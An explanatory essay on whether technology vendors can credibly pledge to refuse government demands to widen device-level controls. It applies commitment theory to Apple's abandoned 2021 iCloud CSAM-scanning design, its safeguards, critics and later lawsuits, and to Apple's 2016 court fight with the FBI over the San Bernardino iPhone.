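# Can technology vendors be believed when they promise to refuse government demands to expand controls on devices?

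## What a promise to refuse a government is, and how to judge one

A device-level control is a function, built into a device or its system software, that checks, reports or restricts what the device does. Some controls follow a rule fixed for the life of the device, while others follow a list or rule that the vendor can change later, usually over the internet. In 2021, for example, Apple proposed having phones check their owners' photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing them with a hash list, a database of short numerical fingerprints of known images. An AI chip can support location verification, a rough check of where the chip is, for example by timing how long its signed replies take to reach known servers.

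Critics of such controls worry that a government could demand additions after launch, such as political cartoons on the hash list or another country on the list of places where a chip must not run. Scope expansion here means using an existing control for targets or purposes beyond those the vendor announced. Vendors tend to respond to this worry with a pledge to refuse, which is a public statement that they will not carry out government demands for scope expansion. Such a pledge is a credible commitment if others have reason to believe it because breaking it would be impossible, visible or damaging to the vendor.

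### Why an updatable control is easier to widen

Suppose a government wants phones to search for a banned pamphlet. If the phone has no image-matching function, the vendor's engineers must design, test and ship one, and the vendor can object that the government is asking for a new product. If the phone already matches photos against a list, someone only has to add the pamphlet's fingerprint to the list. The code stays the same, the phone behaves as it did before, and a person who inspects the list cannot tell which pictures its numbers stand for. A rule fixed in silicon is the hardest to widen, because the vendor would have to make new chips and get owners to replace the old ones.

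Designers still have good reasons to want flexibility. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that mechanisms are more valuable if policymakers can adapt them later, because changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach the market and nobody can foresee every policy use of a mechanism designed today. A buyer of the chip might worry, for the same reasons, that its controls will later be expanded in ways nobody can predict. According to the paper, reliable location reports could show where smuggled chips have ended up and help to deactivate them, which is already a step from reporting to disabling. The paper also warns that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

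### The commitment problem

A vendor may sincerely promise to refuse a government's demands, yet give way later if a ministry threatens to block sales and refusing would cost more than complying. No government is demanding anything on the day of the announcement, so the promise is easy to make and its sincerity is weak evidence of what the vendor will do.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He began by observing that people can gain by giving up freedom of choice. A man who would pay $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Once the seller knows about the bet, $16,000 is the most she can get. The bet works because it changes the buyer's incentives and the seller can see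 that it does.

Promises must also be made binding whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling took that right to be the power to make a promise. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not hold it to its promise to repay.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models the problem as a game in which one player, here the customer, decides whether to trust the other, here the vendor. If she doesn't, both get a modest payoff. If she does, the vendor can earn R by honouring her trust or a larger payoff, T, by abusing it. She can foresee the abuse, so she doesn't trust the vendor, although both would have done better if she had and the vendor had honoured her trust. Now suppose the vendor first posts a hostage, something worth K to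 it that it loses if it abuses her trust. The vendor will honour her trust if K is larger than T − R, and the customer, knowing this, can trust it.

A pledge to refuse differs from Raub's game in an important way, because a government can change T − R, the vendor's gain from breaking the pledge, after the customer has bought the device. The vendor may not want to widen the control, but giving way spares it the punishment for refusing, which the government sets. A hostage that was large enough at launch can therefore be too small five years later, when the vendor sells far more in that country and has more to lose by refusing.

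Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observed that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments, which lose their value if the relationship breaks down. A technology vendor's reputation for protecting customers fits this description fairly well. The vendor may spend years of engineering and advertising on it, and cannot sell it to anyone else once customers stop believing in it. The reputation could therefore serve as a hostage, something the vendor forfeits if it breaks its promise, but its loss would not compensate the people whose devices the government searched. The punishment also depends on customers leaving, and if switching to another phone or chip is expensive, many will complain but stay.

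Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argued that complex contracts are always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every contingency. Pledges are incomplete too. A promise to refuse a "government demand" may not specify whether that includes a request from a state-funded charity or a court order in a private lawsuit. Schelling held that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, since both sides will want to use it when the commitment is tested. A vendor that wants to give in needs an interpretation of its promise that lets it comply without breaking it, and the government has a strong incentive to help it find one.

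Secrecy is a more serious weakness. Schelling argued that a party can stake its reputation only if the public learns both its original position and the outcome, and that an opponent with no public of its own may try to keep the other side's public uninformed. A government order has this effect when it forbids the vendor to mention it.

The reputational stakes can be high when the public does find out. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that even a modest fall in foreign market share could cost the US cloud industry $21.5 billion to $35 billion by 2016. ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) forecast far greater damage to the technology sector as a whole. Because these forecasts came from an advocate of the industry's competitiveness, they are better evidence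 of firms' fears than of their actual losses.

### When companies have resisted

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein used the title phrase for companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, because they stand between the government and the data it wants. He argued that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist. They resist by going to court and insisting on correct procedure, by designing products that are harder to search, and by rallying legislators and the public. He did not welcome all of this. Resistance can bring surveillance before judges and Congress, but a design that blocks lawful searches takes a decision away from elected government. Whether a pledge is credible is a separate question from whether the vendor ought to keep it.

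Companies have resisted government demands less consistently than a general theory of resistance would suggest. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), the *Harvard Law Review*'s reply to Rozenshtein, collects cases of both cooperation and resistance. Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of international cables during the Second World War and continued for thirty years afterwards without any legal basis. The arrangement ended after a Senate committee exposed it in 1976, but the company began cooperating informally again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. AT&T helped the National Security Agency copy internet traffic from October 2001, under a programme that had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorised it and gave the companies involved retroactive immunity. That immunity matters for pledges because it shows that a government can remove companies' legal liability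 after they have complied.

*Cooperation or Resistance?* identifies four factors that help explain which companies resist and when: current events, the technical structure of a company's products, its business model, and the kind of customer it serves. In January 2006 Google refused a US subpoena for users' search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Google was about to launch a censored search engine in China, and many commentators thought it wanted to repair its image. When Microsoft went to court over a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, it could easily follow the rule it sought because it kept customers' data in regional centres. Facebook and Google moved data around the world and would have struggled to obey the same rule.

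Individuals complained for thirteen years about Google scanning Gmail for advertising, and Google stopped in 2017, once corporate customers were uneasy about it. If that pattern holds, the few large firms that buy AI chips in bulk should have more influence over a vendor than millions of phone owners do.

A past refusal is still some evidence, but one has to ask what the company lost by refusing at the time. Eichensehr (2019), in *Digital Switzerlands*, described how American technology companies moved from colluding with governments to countering them, at least some of the time, and noted that they could easily switch back.

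### Four questions and an invented example

Four questions follow from this, and they apply to any pledge to refuse:

1. Can the vendor technically comply?
2. What can this particular state do to the vendor?
3. Would outsiders notice if the vendor complied?
4. What would refusal cost, compared with compliance?

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. A government tells a vendor to add entries to a list, which the vendor is able to do, and hints at a sales ban. The vendor's market in the country is worth 20 units, and it estimates a 0.5 probability of losing that market if it refuses, so its expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 20 = 10. Its reputation is worth 30 units, but it estimates only a 0.2 probability that outsiders would discover its compliance, so its expected loss from complying is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The vendor complies because that expected loss is smaller.

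If independent researchers can inspect the list, the probability of discovery rises to 0.6 and the expected loss from complying rises to 18, so the vendor refuses. The vendor switches from complying to refusing when the probability reaches one in three. Its decision changes even though its managers are no braver, and the wording of its pledge may be the same.

The government can respond with a secrecy order, which might lower the probability of discovery again. It can also make its threat of a ban more certain, but with the probability of discovery at 0.6, the vendor would have to think the ban more than 90 percent likely before it would comply. The example also ignores timing. Western Union's customers learned of the cable copying three decades late, by which time the managers who agreed to it had little to fear.

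The arithmetic also leaves out consequences that vendors don't weigh against revenue. An executive under a legal duty that a court will enforce may not consider revenue when deciding whether to comply. Some founders and managers refuse out of conviction and would do so even at a loss. A concession can also hurt a vendor much more than it first appears to, because a vendor that has obliged one government has lost its best excuse for refusing the next. Engineers can also decline to do the work, resign, or talk to the press; the public first heard about AT&T's copying room from one of the company's engineers.

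### Home states and host states

A state's power over a vendor depends heavily on whether the vendor is based there. A vendor's home state is the one where it has its headquarters, and the vendor cannot escape that state's orders by leaving a market. The home state of both Apple and Nvidia is the United States. A host state is one where the vendor sells or manufactures but is not based. A host state can badly hurt the vendor by closing its market, seizing local assets or arresting local staff, but the vendor can leave.

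Host governments worry that a foreign vendor will spy or obstruct on behalf of its home government. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2025) describes how companies try to reassure them by encrypting data, storing it locally, challenging their home government in court, moving their legal seat, or handing control to a local trustee. From 2015, Microsoft offered German clients cloud services operated by a trustee, Deutsche Telekom, and could get access only if the trustee or the customer approved. The partners ended the arrangement in 2018 because of high prices and problems with performance and security. The clothing retailer Shein moved its headquarters from China to Singapore but still depends on Chinese suppliers, which gives Beijing many ways to put pressure on it.

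TikTok's Chinese owner went further than most vendors. It offered to run the video app's American service on a trustee's infrastructure, and a draft agreement would have let US agencies demand changes to the app's source code. Congress was not persuaded, and in April 2024 it passed a law requiring a sale or a ban. Chander notes that the plan would have given Washington many of the powers it criticised Beijing for holding. A vendor can become more independent of one government by submitting to another, but this does not help users who fear both.

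### Responses short of obedience

A vendor that objects to a government demand can challenge it in court instead of obeying or openly defying the state. Microsoft sued the US government in 2016 over its routine use of open-ended secrecy orders, and dropped the case after the Justice Department issued narrower guidelines in October 2017. Litigation works where courts are independent and the law is unsettled. It also gives the vendor time and, unless the proceedings are closed, publicity. But a company that loses must normally obey, so a pledge that amounts to "we will appeal" is much weaker than a pledge to refuse.

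The vendor can withdraw the feature from the country concerned. If the feature is the control itself, such as a photo scanner, withdrawal removes what the government hoped to expand. If it is a protection, such as strong encryption, withdrawal may keep the vendor's promise to users elsewhere, while users in that country lose the protection the promise was supposed to secure.

Leaving the market altogether is more expensive. According to Chander, a vendor that leaves has fewer customers, less data, and a smaller base over which to spread fixed expenses. A threat to leave is believable mainly where the market is small or the vendor is hard to replace, and it does not work against the vendor's home state. The vendor also does not always decide whether to leave, since a host state can expel it and its home state can order it to stay away.

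The remaining possibility is that the vendor cannot comply. This differs from the others because the vendor arranges it before any demand arrives. Schelling mentions trucks that carried the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." Threatening the driver is pointless if he cannot open the doors. The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because threatening a voter is pointless if he cannot prove how he voted. For a technology vendor, the nearest equivalent is encryption for which only the users hold the keys. Chander notes that such encryption interferes with spam filtering, fraud detection and targeted advertising.

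It is also hard for a vendor to remain unable to comply when its product receives updates. A vendor that cannot read its customers' data may later be able to ship software that can, and a government may order it to try. The same problem arises in proposals for governance features on AI chips, such as flexHEG, a tamper-resistant unit that enforces updatable rules. If the vendor alone can approve updates, it can approve one that it promised to refuse.

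## Apple's 2021 promise not to widen its list of abuse images

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as they were uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. It planned to begin in the United States later that year. Other companies already scanned photos on their servers for such images. Apple could have done the same, because it held the encryption keys to its customers' iCloud photos, but it proposed to do the first part of the search on the customer's device. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) argued that this was better for privacy because Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

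### How Apple meant the system to work

Apple (2021) explained the design in a threat model review, a document that examines how someone might misuse a system. In the United States, the only non-governmental organisation that may legally possess CSAM is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house for reports of it. Because Apple could not hold the images, NCMEC and at least one organisation abroad would compute the fingerprints and send those to Apple. Apple would keep only the fingerprints that organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted. It would then blind the list, or encrypt it so that nobody could read the entries from a phone, and build it into the operating system.

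When a user uploaded a photo, the phone would use an Apple algorithm called NeuralHash to compute a perceptual hash, a fingerprint meant to stay the same if someone resizes, crops or recompresses the picture. The phone would compare the hash with the blinded list and put the result, which it could not read, in an encrypted package called a safety voucher, along with a low-resolution copy of the photo. It would then upload the voucher with the photo. If iCloud Photos was switched off, the phone would not hash any photos.

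Apple's servers could not open a matching voucher until the account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. The system used threshold secret sharing. Each matching voucher gave the servers one point on a curve that encoded a key. It takes two points to determine a straight line, and 30 to determine a curve of degree 29. The servers could therefore compute the key once they had enough matches, but fewer matches would reveal nothing about it. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers to stop Apple from counting the matches in accounts below the threshold.

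Above the threshold, the servers could open only the matching vouchers. A second, independent hash would check the low-resolution copies, in case someone had doctored innocent pictures to fool NeuralHash. Apple's reviewers would then look at the copies. If they saw CSAM, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million ordinary photos and none among about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. Apple then assumed a far worse rate of one in a million and set the threshold at 30 matches to meet its target. If errors are independent, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average at that rate, and the probability of 30 or more would be about one in 10³³. The probability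 would reach one in a trillion only in a library of nearly six million photos. However, errors may well be correlated, because people take many near-identical shots of the same scene. The calculation also covers only accidental matches, whereas critics were mainly worried about deliberate use of the system by governments.

### The promise

Apple's FAQ included the question of whether governments could force the company to add other images to its list. In the first version, Apple answered that it will "refuse any such demands", as Silicon Republic reported. In version 1.1, it wrote that it "would refuse such demands" and that the design prevented such additions. In its threat model review, Apple promised to refuse all requests to add images other than child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and all requests to have its reviewers report anything other than CSAM.

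To support its promise, Apple wrote that governments had previously demanded changes that would degrade users' privacy, and that it had "steadfastly refused those demands". The best-known demand came from the FBI, which in 2016 wanted special software to get into a locked iPhone. Apple objected that it would have to build something new, but that objection would not have applied to adding an entry to an existing list. Critics could also cite Apple's concessions in China.

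The promise's wording also had gaps. Countries disagree about what counts as an illegal image of a child, and some include drawings. A government could therefore have asked for additions that were CSAM under its own law, and Apple could have agreed without obviously breaking its word. Apple did not say what it would do if it refused a demand, lost in court and received a binding order.

### What the design enforced and what was only policy

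Cryptography enforced some of the system's limits. The phone could not determine which photos matched, and the servers could not read the vouchers of an account below the match threshold. Apple staff could not have bypassed these limits, even under a court order, unless Apple first changed the software.

Other limits depended on that software. The scanner looked only at photos being uploaded to iCloud, compared them only with the built-in list, and used a threshold that Apple had fixed in the code. Security researchers could inspect the code and confirm these limits. But Apple writes and signs every version of its operating system, so it could have removed any of them in an update.

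Only policy limited Apple's scanner to images of child abuse. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, pointed out in *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, that it would have matched a political cartoon equally well. He found the proposal technically impressive but objected to what the cryptography did not cover. According to *crypto in context*, a later paper on the social side of cryptographic design, hardly anyone questioned whether Apple's security proofs were sound.

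### How far the safeguards would have held

Apple knew that it could not check what NCMEC sent. In its threat model, it assumed that non-abuse images might get onto the list, whether by mistake or because someone had coerced a child-safety organisation. The safeguards have to be judged by whether they would still work if that happened, or if a government ordered everyone involved to keep quiet.

The rule about two jurisdictions would have stopped a single government from planting an image through a single organisation. If Beijing had forced a Chinese charity to submit a picture of a protest, Apple's software would have discarded it unless an organisation in another jurisdiction had submitted it too. A secrecy order on the charity would not have changed that. But two governments working together could have defeated the rule, and allied intelligence services cooperate closely on matters such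 as terrorism. Apple's documents named only one organisation, NCMEC, and a US appeals court had ruled in 2016 that NCMEC was a governmental entity bound by the constitutional limits on searches. Apple would also have chosen which organisations to accept, so a government could have pressured Apple over that choice.

Apple also promised to ship the same list to every iPhone and iPad in the world, so no government could have had its own list or a special list for one suspect. If Apple had added an image for India, phones in Germany would have been checked for it too, which would have given Apple more reason to refuse India. Apple wrote that it could not supply targeted users with a different list even under coercion, but this was true only while it kept distributing one operating system to everybody. In 2016 the FBI had demanded that Apple make a version for one phone.

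Apple said it would publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the entire list, for each version of the operating system. Users could compare it with the one shown in their phone's settings, and a mismatch would have shown that their phone had a different list. An addition to the worldwide list would also have changed the root hash, but so would every routine update, and nobody could have told from the new hash what Apple had added. Apple could have obeyed a secrecy order without publishing anything false, because the published hash would have correctly matched the tampered list.

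Audits would have gone further. On 10 August, Boston University's post *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) criticised the system's lack of accountability. Three days later, MacRumors's *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple had offered, in its threat model review, to let outsiders audit the list. The child-safety organisations would attest to what they had submitted, and Apple would prove to an auditor, in a secure room on its campus, that the list contained exactly the overlap between the submissions. The auditor would see neither the images nor the raw hashes.

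Such an audit would have caught Apple adding an entry by itself, which is the simplest way to obey a government. It would have missed a banned pamphlet that two organisations had both submitted, because the auditor would be checking the overlap and not the pictures. A government might also have forbidden an auditor to publish what it found. The public would then have had to draw its own conclusions from the absence of a report. (Cryptographers have since worked on hash lists that anyone can verify, which would reduce the need to trust an auditor.)

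Apple designed the threshold to prevent false alarms, but it would also have obstructed censors. Someone with one copy of a forbidden pamphlet would have produced only one match, and Apple would have learned nothing from it. To find that person, a government would have needed Apple to lower the threshold. Apple had promised to publish the threshold for each version of its software and to let users see it on their phones, so a cut from 30 to 1 would have been hard to hide. A government looking for people with large collections of political material would not have needed a lower threshold.

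In the last step, Apple's reviewers were to confirm that the pictures showed child abuse, without knowing which list entry each picture had matched. If they saw 30 political cartoons, they would have reported nobody and told Apple's engineers that something was wrong. Apple concluded that a tampered list could do no harm unless someone also told the reviewers what to flag and coerced them into flagging it. That is correct about reports, but Apple's servers would already have opened the vouchers by then, and Apple would have known which account held the cartoons. A court could have ordered Apple to hand over that information, whatever the reviewers had decided. The reviewers were also Apple's employees, so a government able to compel Apple could probably have compelled them.

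The safeguards would have made it risky for Apple to add an entry in secret. They gave much less protection against an entry added through the approved organisations, and gave Apple no defence against a lawful public order. If a parliament had openly required Apple to search for terrorist propaganda, the audits would have confirmed that Apple was complying.

### The critics

Murdoch thought that governments were likely to ask for more categories of content whatever Apple wanted. He noted that Britain might use a technical capability notice, a normally secret order that requires a company to keep or build the ability to assist with warrants. A company under a binding order to expand the list might have to choose between complying and leaving the market, and Apple had refused to say which it would do. A vendor that means to refuse a lawful order must be ready to leave, and Apple would not commit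 to that even when nobody was threatening it. Its reluctance is understandable, since a public threat to leave Britain would have alarmed customers and investors over a demand that might never come.

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University had more direct experience than most of Apple's critics because they had built an experimental system that detected CSAM in encrypted messages. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, described Apple's system as nearly identical to theirs. In the *Washington Post*, the two researchers said that they had written the only peer-reviewed publication on how to build such a system and had concluded that it was dangerous. It "could be easily repurposed for surveillance and censorship", they wrote, in a line quoted in Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's*. A service could swap in a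 different database without its users noticing. They also worried that malicious users could exploit false matches to get innocent people into trouble. Apple had answers to some of these concerns, including the root hash and the second hash on its servers, but neither addressed an order to change the list for everyone.

In October 2021 *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security experts, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, extended the argument to all scanning on users' devices. It argued that such scanning would create serious risks for everyone while giving the police doubtful help. Criminals could evade it, for example by altering images or avoiding the service, while law-abiding users would have their private data searched without any suspicion against them. People can keep a file from a scanner on a company's servers by not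 uploading it, but a modest change in software could extend a scanner on the phone to files that never leave the device. Abelson and colleagues therefore gave little weight to the promise that Apple would scan only uploads.

These critics mostly imagined a government changing the list. Jain, Crețu, Cully and de Montjoye examined the matching algorithm in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023). Modern perceptual hashes come from neural networks, and the researchers trained one network to recognise both copies of known images, its advertised purpose, and the face of one chosen person. It identified that person about 67 percent of the time and was no worse at matching known images. Because it did not work as a general face-recognition system, ordinary tests would be unlikely to expose the second function. Whoever controlled the list could switch that function on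 by adding a single image that looked like illegal material.

The result weakens Apple's argument from code inspection, because researchers could have confirmed that every iPhone ran the same network without knowing everything the network did. The attack requires someone who can supply or alter the algorithm, which in Apple's system means Apple or a government that has coerced it. Apple's other safeguards would also have made the attack harder. At a 67 percent success rate, a phone would need about 45 photos of the target to produce 30 matches on average, so the search would mostly find the target's friends and relatives. The second hash would probably have rejected those matches, and a reviewer would have seen an ordinary face. A vendor that copied the scanner without the review stage would lack that protection.

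### Apple's replies and the case for scanning

Apple's best argument was that outsiders would be more likely to notice an expansion of its system than of ordinary server scanning. A company that scans photos on its own servers can change what it looks for overnight, and nobody outside can see the change. Apple proposed to put the matching code and an encrypted copy of the list on devices that security researchers could examine, and to publish the threshold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that even a carefully designed and narrow backdoor remained a backdoor. Apple's system would have been more transparent than scanning on the server but more intrusive than not scanning at all, so whether it was an improvement depends on what one thinks would have happened without it.

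There is a strong case for finding abuse images. Each time someone shares one, it harms the person in it again, and matching against known images can find copies without anyone looking through the rest of a user's photos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* describes hash matching as one layer among several, alongside tools that detect new abuse images or signs of grooming. The foundation, a British organisation that assesses such material, compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. On this view, the fact that some offenders would have evaded Apple's scanner is only a weak objection to it. In 2023 Apple filed only 267 reports with NCMEC, while Google filed 1.47 million, a figure that *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years* (Maruf, 2026) takes from a later lawsuit.

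Apple wanted to detect abuse without reading everyone's photos, and a design with that aim needs a list that people can update as they identify new images. This explains why Apple was willing to rely on a pledge, but it doesn't make the pledge more credible.

### Withdrawal

On 3 September 2021, less than a month after the announcement, Apple said it would take more time to collect opinions and make improvements. It never released the system. In December 2022 Apple told the magazine *Wired* it had dropped the plan. The same day, it announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys to most stored data, including photos, only on the user's devices. Apple cannot scan the stored photos of customers who turn the setting on.

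In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, asked Apple why it had dropped its plan to scan for abuse images. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new openings and could lead to a "slippery slope". He wrote that searching for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could create a desire to search other encrypted systems for other types.

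This was the critics' argument about scope. Two years earlier, Apple had maintained that its safeguards and its resolve to refuse demands would keep the search narrow. The letter does not prove that Apple would have given in, since a company can sincerely intend to refuse demands and later decide that it would rather not face them. But Apple was no longer willing to defend scanning by promising to refuse. By the time of the letter, it was also defending itself against people who wanted it to scan, so it had an interest in making the dangers sound large.

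### Lawsuits for not scanning

The cancelled plan helped Apple's opponents in court, because Apple had built and announced a detector and could hardly say that detection was impossible. *Apple Says Section 230 Dooms ICloud Child Porn Claims* (Clough, 2024) describes a proposed class action, which Apple was fighting by October 2024, that accused the company of "privacy-washing". Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post.

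Two women who use the names Amy and Jessica brought a larger case in December 2024. They said that images of their abuse as children were still circulating on iCloud. *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*, in The Next Web, traced their claim to the system that Apple had announced and then shelved. Novak Jones reported for Reuters that they sued on behalf of 2,680 people and estimated the damages at up to $32.8 billion. They also wanted the court to order changes to iCloud.

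Judge Noël Wise, of the federal district court in San Jose, dismissed the case on 13 July 2026. She held that choosing whether to use a tool like NeuralHash is a decision about moderating other people's content, which Section 230 protects even if a company knows in general that offenders use its service. She was plainly unhappy with the result, and wrote that no law obliges companies to look for CSAM and that legislators who want them to do so must require it, with some loss of privacy for millions of people. The plaintiffs cannot refile, but their lawyer told reporters that they were considering their options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman expected the dispute to go to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In his blog post *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning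 iCloud Items for CSAM*, he called Apple's reversal an apparent unforced error that had guaranteed pressure from governments and victims, because Apple had shown that it was willing to intervene.

The West Virginia Attorney General, JB McCuskey, also sued Apple on 19 February 2026, accusing it of knowingly letting people use iCloud to store and distribute CSAM. His office called it the first government lawsuit of its kind. He wants Apple to detect and report the images. The case moved to federal court and then back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*. According to Douglas (2026), in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, it will stay in the state's courts, which Wise's ruling does not bind.

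Apple's 2021 promise to refuse government demands to widen its list of abuse images was never tested, because Apple cancelled the scanner before it ran on any customer's phone. McCuskey's suit doesn't test it either, since the suit is a government demand to start scanning and the promise covered demands to widen a scan already running. If he wins, or if Congress takes up Wise's suggestion, Apple may one day operate a list that governments can ask it to expand.

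## Apple and the United States government: locked iPhones, backups and app removals

In 2021, Apple wrote that it had steadfastly refused government demands to weaken its customers' privacy. Its best evidence was a court fight with the FBI over one locked iPhone. The fight arose from a change Apple made in September 2014 in iOS 8, a new version of the iPhone's operating system.

### How iOS 8 locked Apple out

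Before iOS 8, police with a warrant could send Apple a locked iPhone and receive its photos, text messages and call records. The phone encrypted these files with a key that depended only on its hardware, so it could decrypt them without the owner's help. Apple's technicians started the phone with a special tool and copied the files.

In iOS 8, Apple made the keys for most personal data also depend on the owner's passcode. Each iPhone's processor contains a secret number that software can use but cannot read. When the owner enters the passcode, the processor combines it with the secret number to compute a key that unlocks the file keys. After a restart, nobody can read those files until someone enters the passcode, which Apple does not have. Apple announced that it could therefore no longer extract this data from locked phones, even in response to a warrant.

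Someone without the passcode can still try to guess it. Each guess has to be tested on the phone itself, because the secret number never leaves the processor, and Apple tuned the calculation to take about 80 milliseconds per guess. At that speed, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes. Trying every six-character passcode made of lower-case letters and digits would take five and a half years.

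iOS also protected people with short passcodes by making the user wait after several wrong guesses, for up to an hour after the ninth. Owners could set the phone to erase its keys after the tenth. Apple no longer had a way to read a locked phone, but on older models these protections were part of the operating system, so Apple could still write a replacement that made the passcode easy to guess.

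### What the FBI wanted Apple to write

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c owned by the county government. The county agreed to a search, but nobody had the four-digit passcode, and ten wrong guesses might have made the data permanently unreadable.

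The Justice Department went to court on 16 February 2016 with the *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016). It relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the order the same day. As The IP Law Blog noted, she had not heard from Apple first, but she allowed it to ask for relief if the burden was unreasonable. Apple was to supply software that would

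- stop the phone from erasing its keys after ten wrong guesses,
- let the FBI send guesses from a computer instead of tapping them in by hand, and
- remove the waiting times that iOS added between guesses.

The FBI would then find the passcode itself. It might also have been able to write the software, but the phone would not have run it. Before an iPhone starts an operating system, it checks for a digital signature that only the holder of Apple's secret signing key can produce. The government therefore asked for "Apple-signed software", a phrase Nagel quotes in a commentary on the dispute.

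The order limited the software to Farook's phone. Apple would write the phone's unique identifier into the code, and changing it would invalidate Apple's signature. But once the software existed, Apple could have changed the identifier and signed a copy for another phone with very little work. Investigators already wanted Apple's help with other devices. On 17 February Apple's lawyer Marc Zwillinger sent a New York judge a list of other All Writs Act orders Apple had received in recent months, covering about a dozen devices. Zwillinger (2016) wrote that the issue "remains quite pressing".

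### Apple's objections and the FBI's case

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, published *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) on the day of the order. He called the demand unprecedented and a threat to customers' security. On 25 February Apple asked the court to vacate the order.

Apple argued in part that complying would be too burdensome. Erik Neuenschwander, who seven years later wrote Apple's letter against scanning iCloud, estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to build the software. That is very little for a company of Apple's size, so Apple put more weight on what would follow. It would have to guard the software against thieves or rebuild it for each new request, and it expected a great many requests, including some from foreign governments. Apple also argued that Congress had deliberately left companies like it out of a 1994 law that requires telephone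 carriers to make their networks tappable, and that a court could not impose what Congress had declined to enact.

Apple also made a more unusual argument, that the order would compel speech. American courts have treated computer code as expression protected by the First Amendment, and Apple contended that having to write and sign code it considered dangerous would force it to express a view it rejected. Digital Trends' *Apple files a motion to vacate the FBI’s request* quotes the passage, in which Apple also objected to viewpoint discrimination. If courts had accepted the compelled-speech argument, it would have protected Apple against many future orders to write software.

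The government had a strong case on the facts. It had a warrant and the phone owner's consent, and it was investigating a mass murder in which others might have helped. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. In its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the Justice Department attributed Apple's refusal to concern for its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". The department meant this as criticism, but a customer could have found it reassuring that refusing was good for Apple's business.

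In March the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) said that Apple might need only six of its roughly 100,000 employees for two weeks to write the software. A footnote added that if Apple preferred not to write it, the government might seek the iPhone's source code and Apple's signing key. With those, the FBI could have made software for any iPhone, whether or not Apple refused.

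### A judge in New York disagrees

On 29 February, while the California case was pending, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein ruled for Apple in Brooklyn. The phone in his case belonged to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a drug charge. It ran iOS 7, so Apple could still extract some data with its existing tool, without writing new software. Prosecutors said Apple had done this for the government at least 70 times since 2008. The company had been ready to do it again until October 2015, when Orenstein, who doubted that the law allowed such orders, asked whether it objected.

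Apple then objected. Its reply mentioned staff time and harm to its reputation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. Apple had given the same help dozens of times without objecting, so the judge's invitation and the company's new public stance on encryption probably contributed to the change.

In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016), Orenstein held that the government had not shown that the All Writs Act permitted the order. The Act allows only orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", which the government read to include anything Congress had not forbidden. Orenstein thought this reading would let courts grant powers that Congress had considered and chosen not to grant. *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), by ZwillGen, a law firm that represented Apple, stresses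 that he was deciding whether this one old statute settled the issue, not whether the government should ever have such a power. Orenstein added that he would have refused the order even if the Act did apply, because Apple was too far removed from Feng's crime, the order would burden the company, and the government had not shown that it needed Apple's help.

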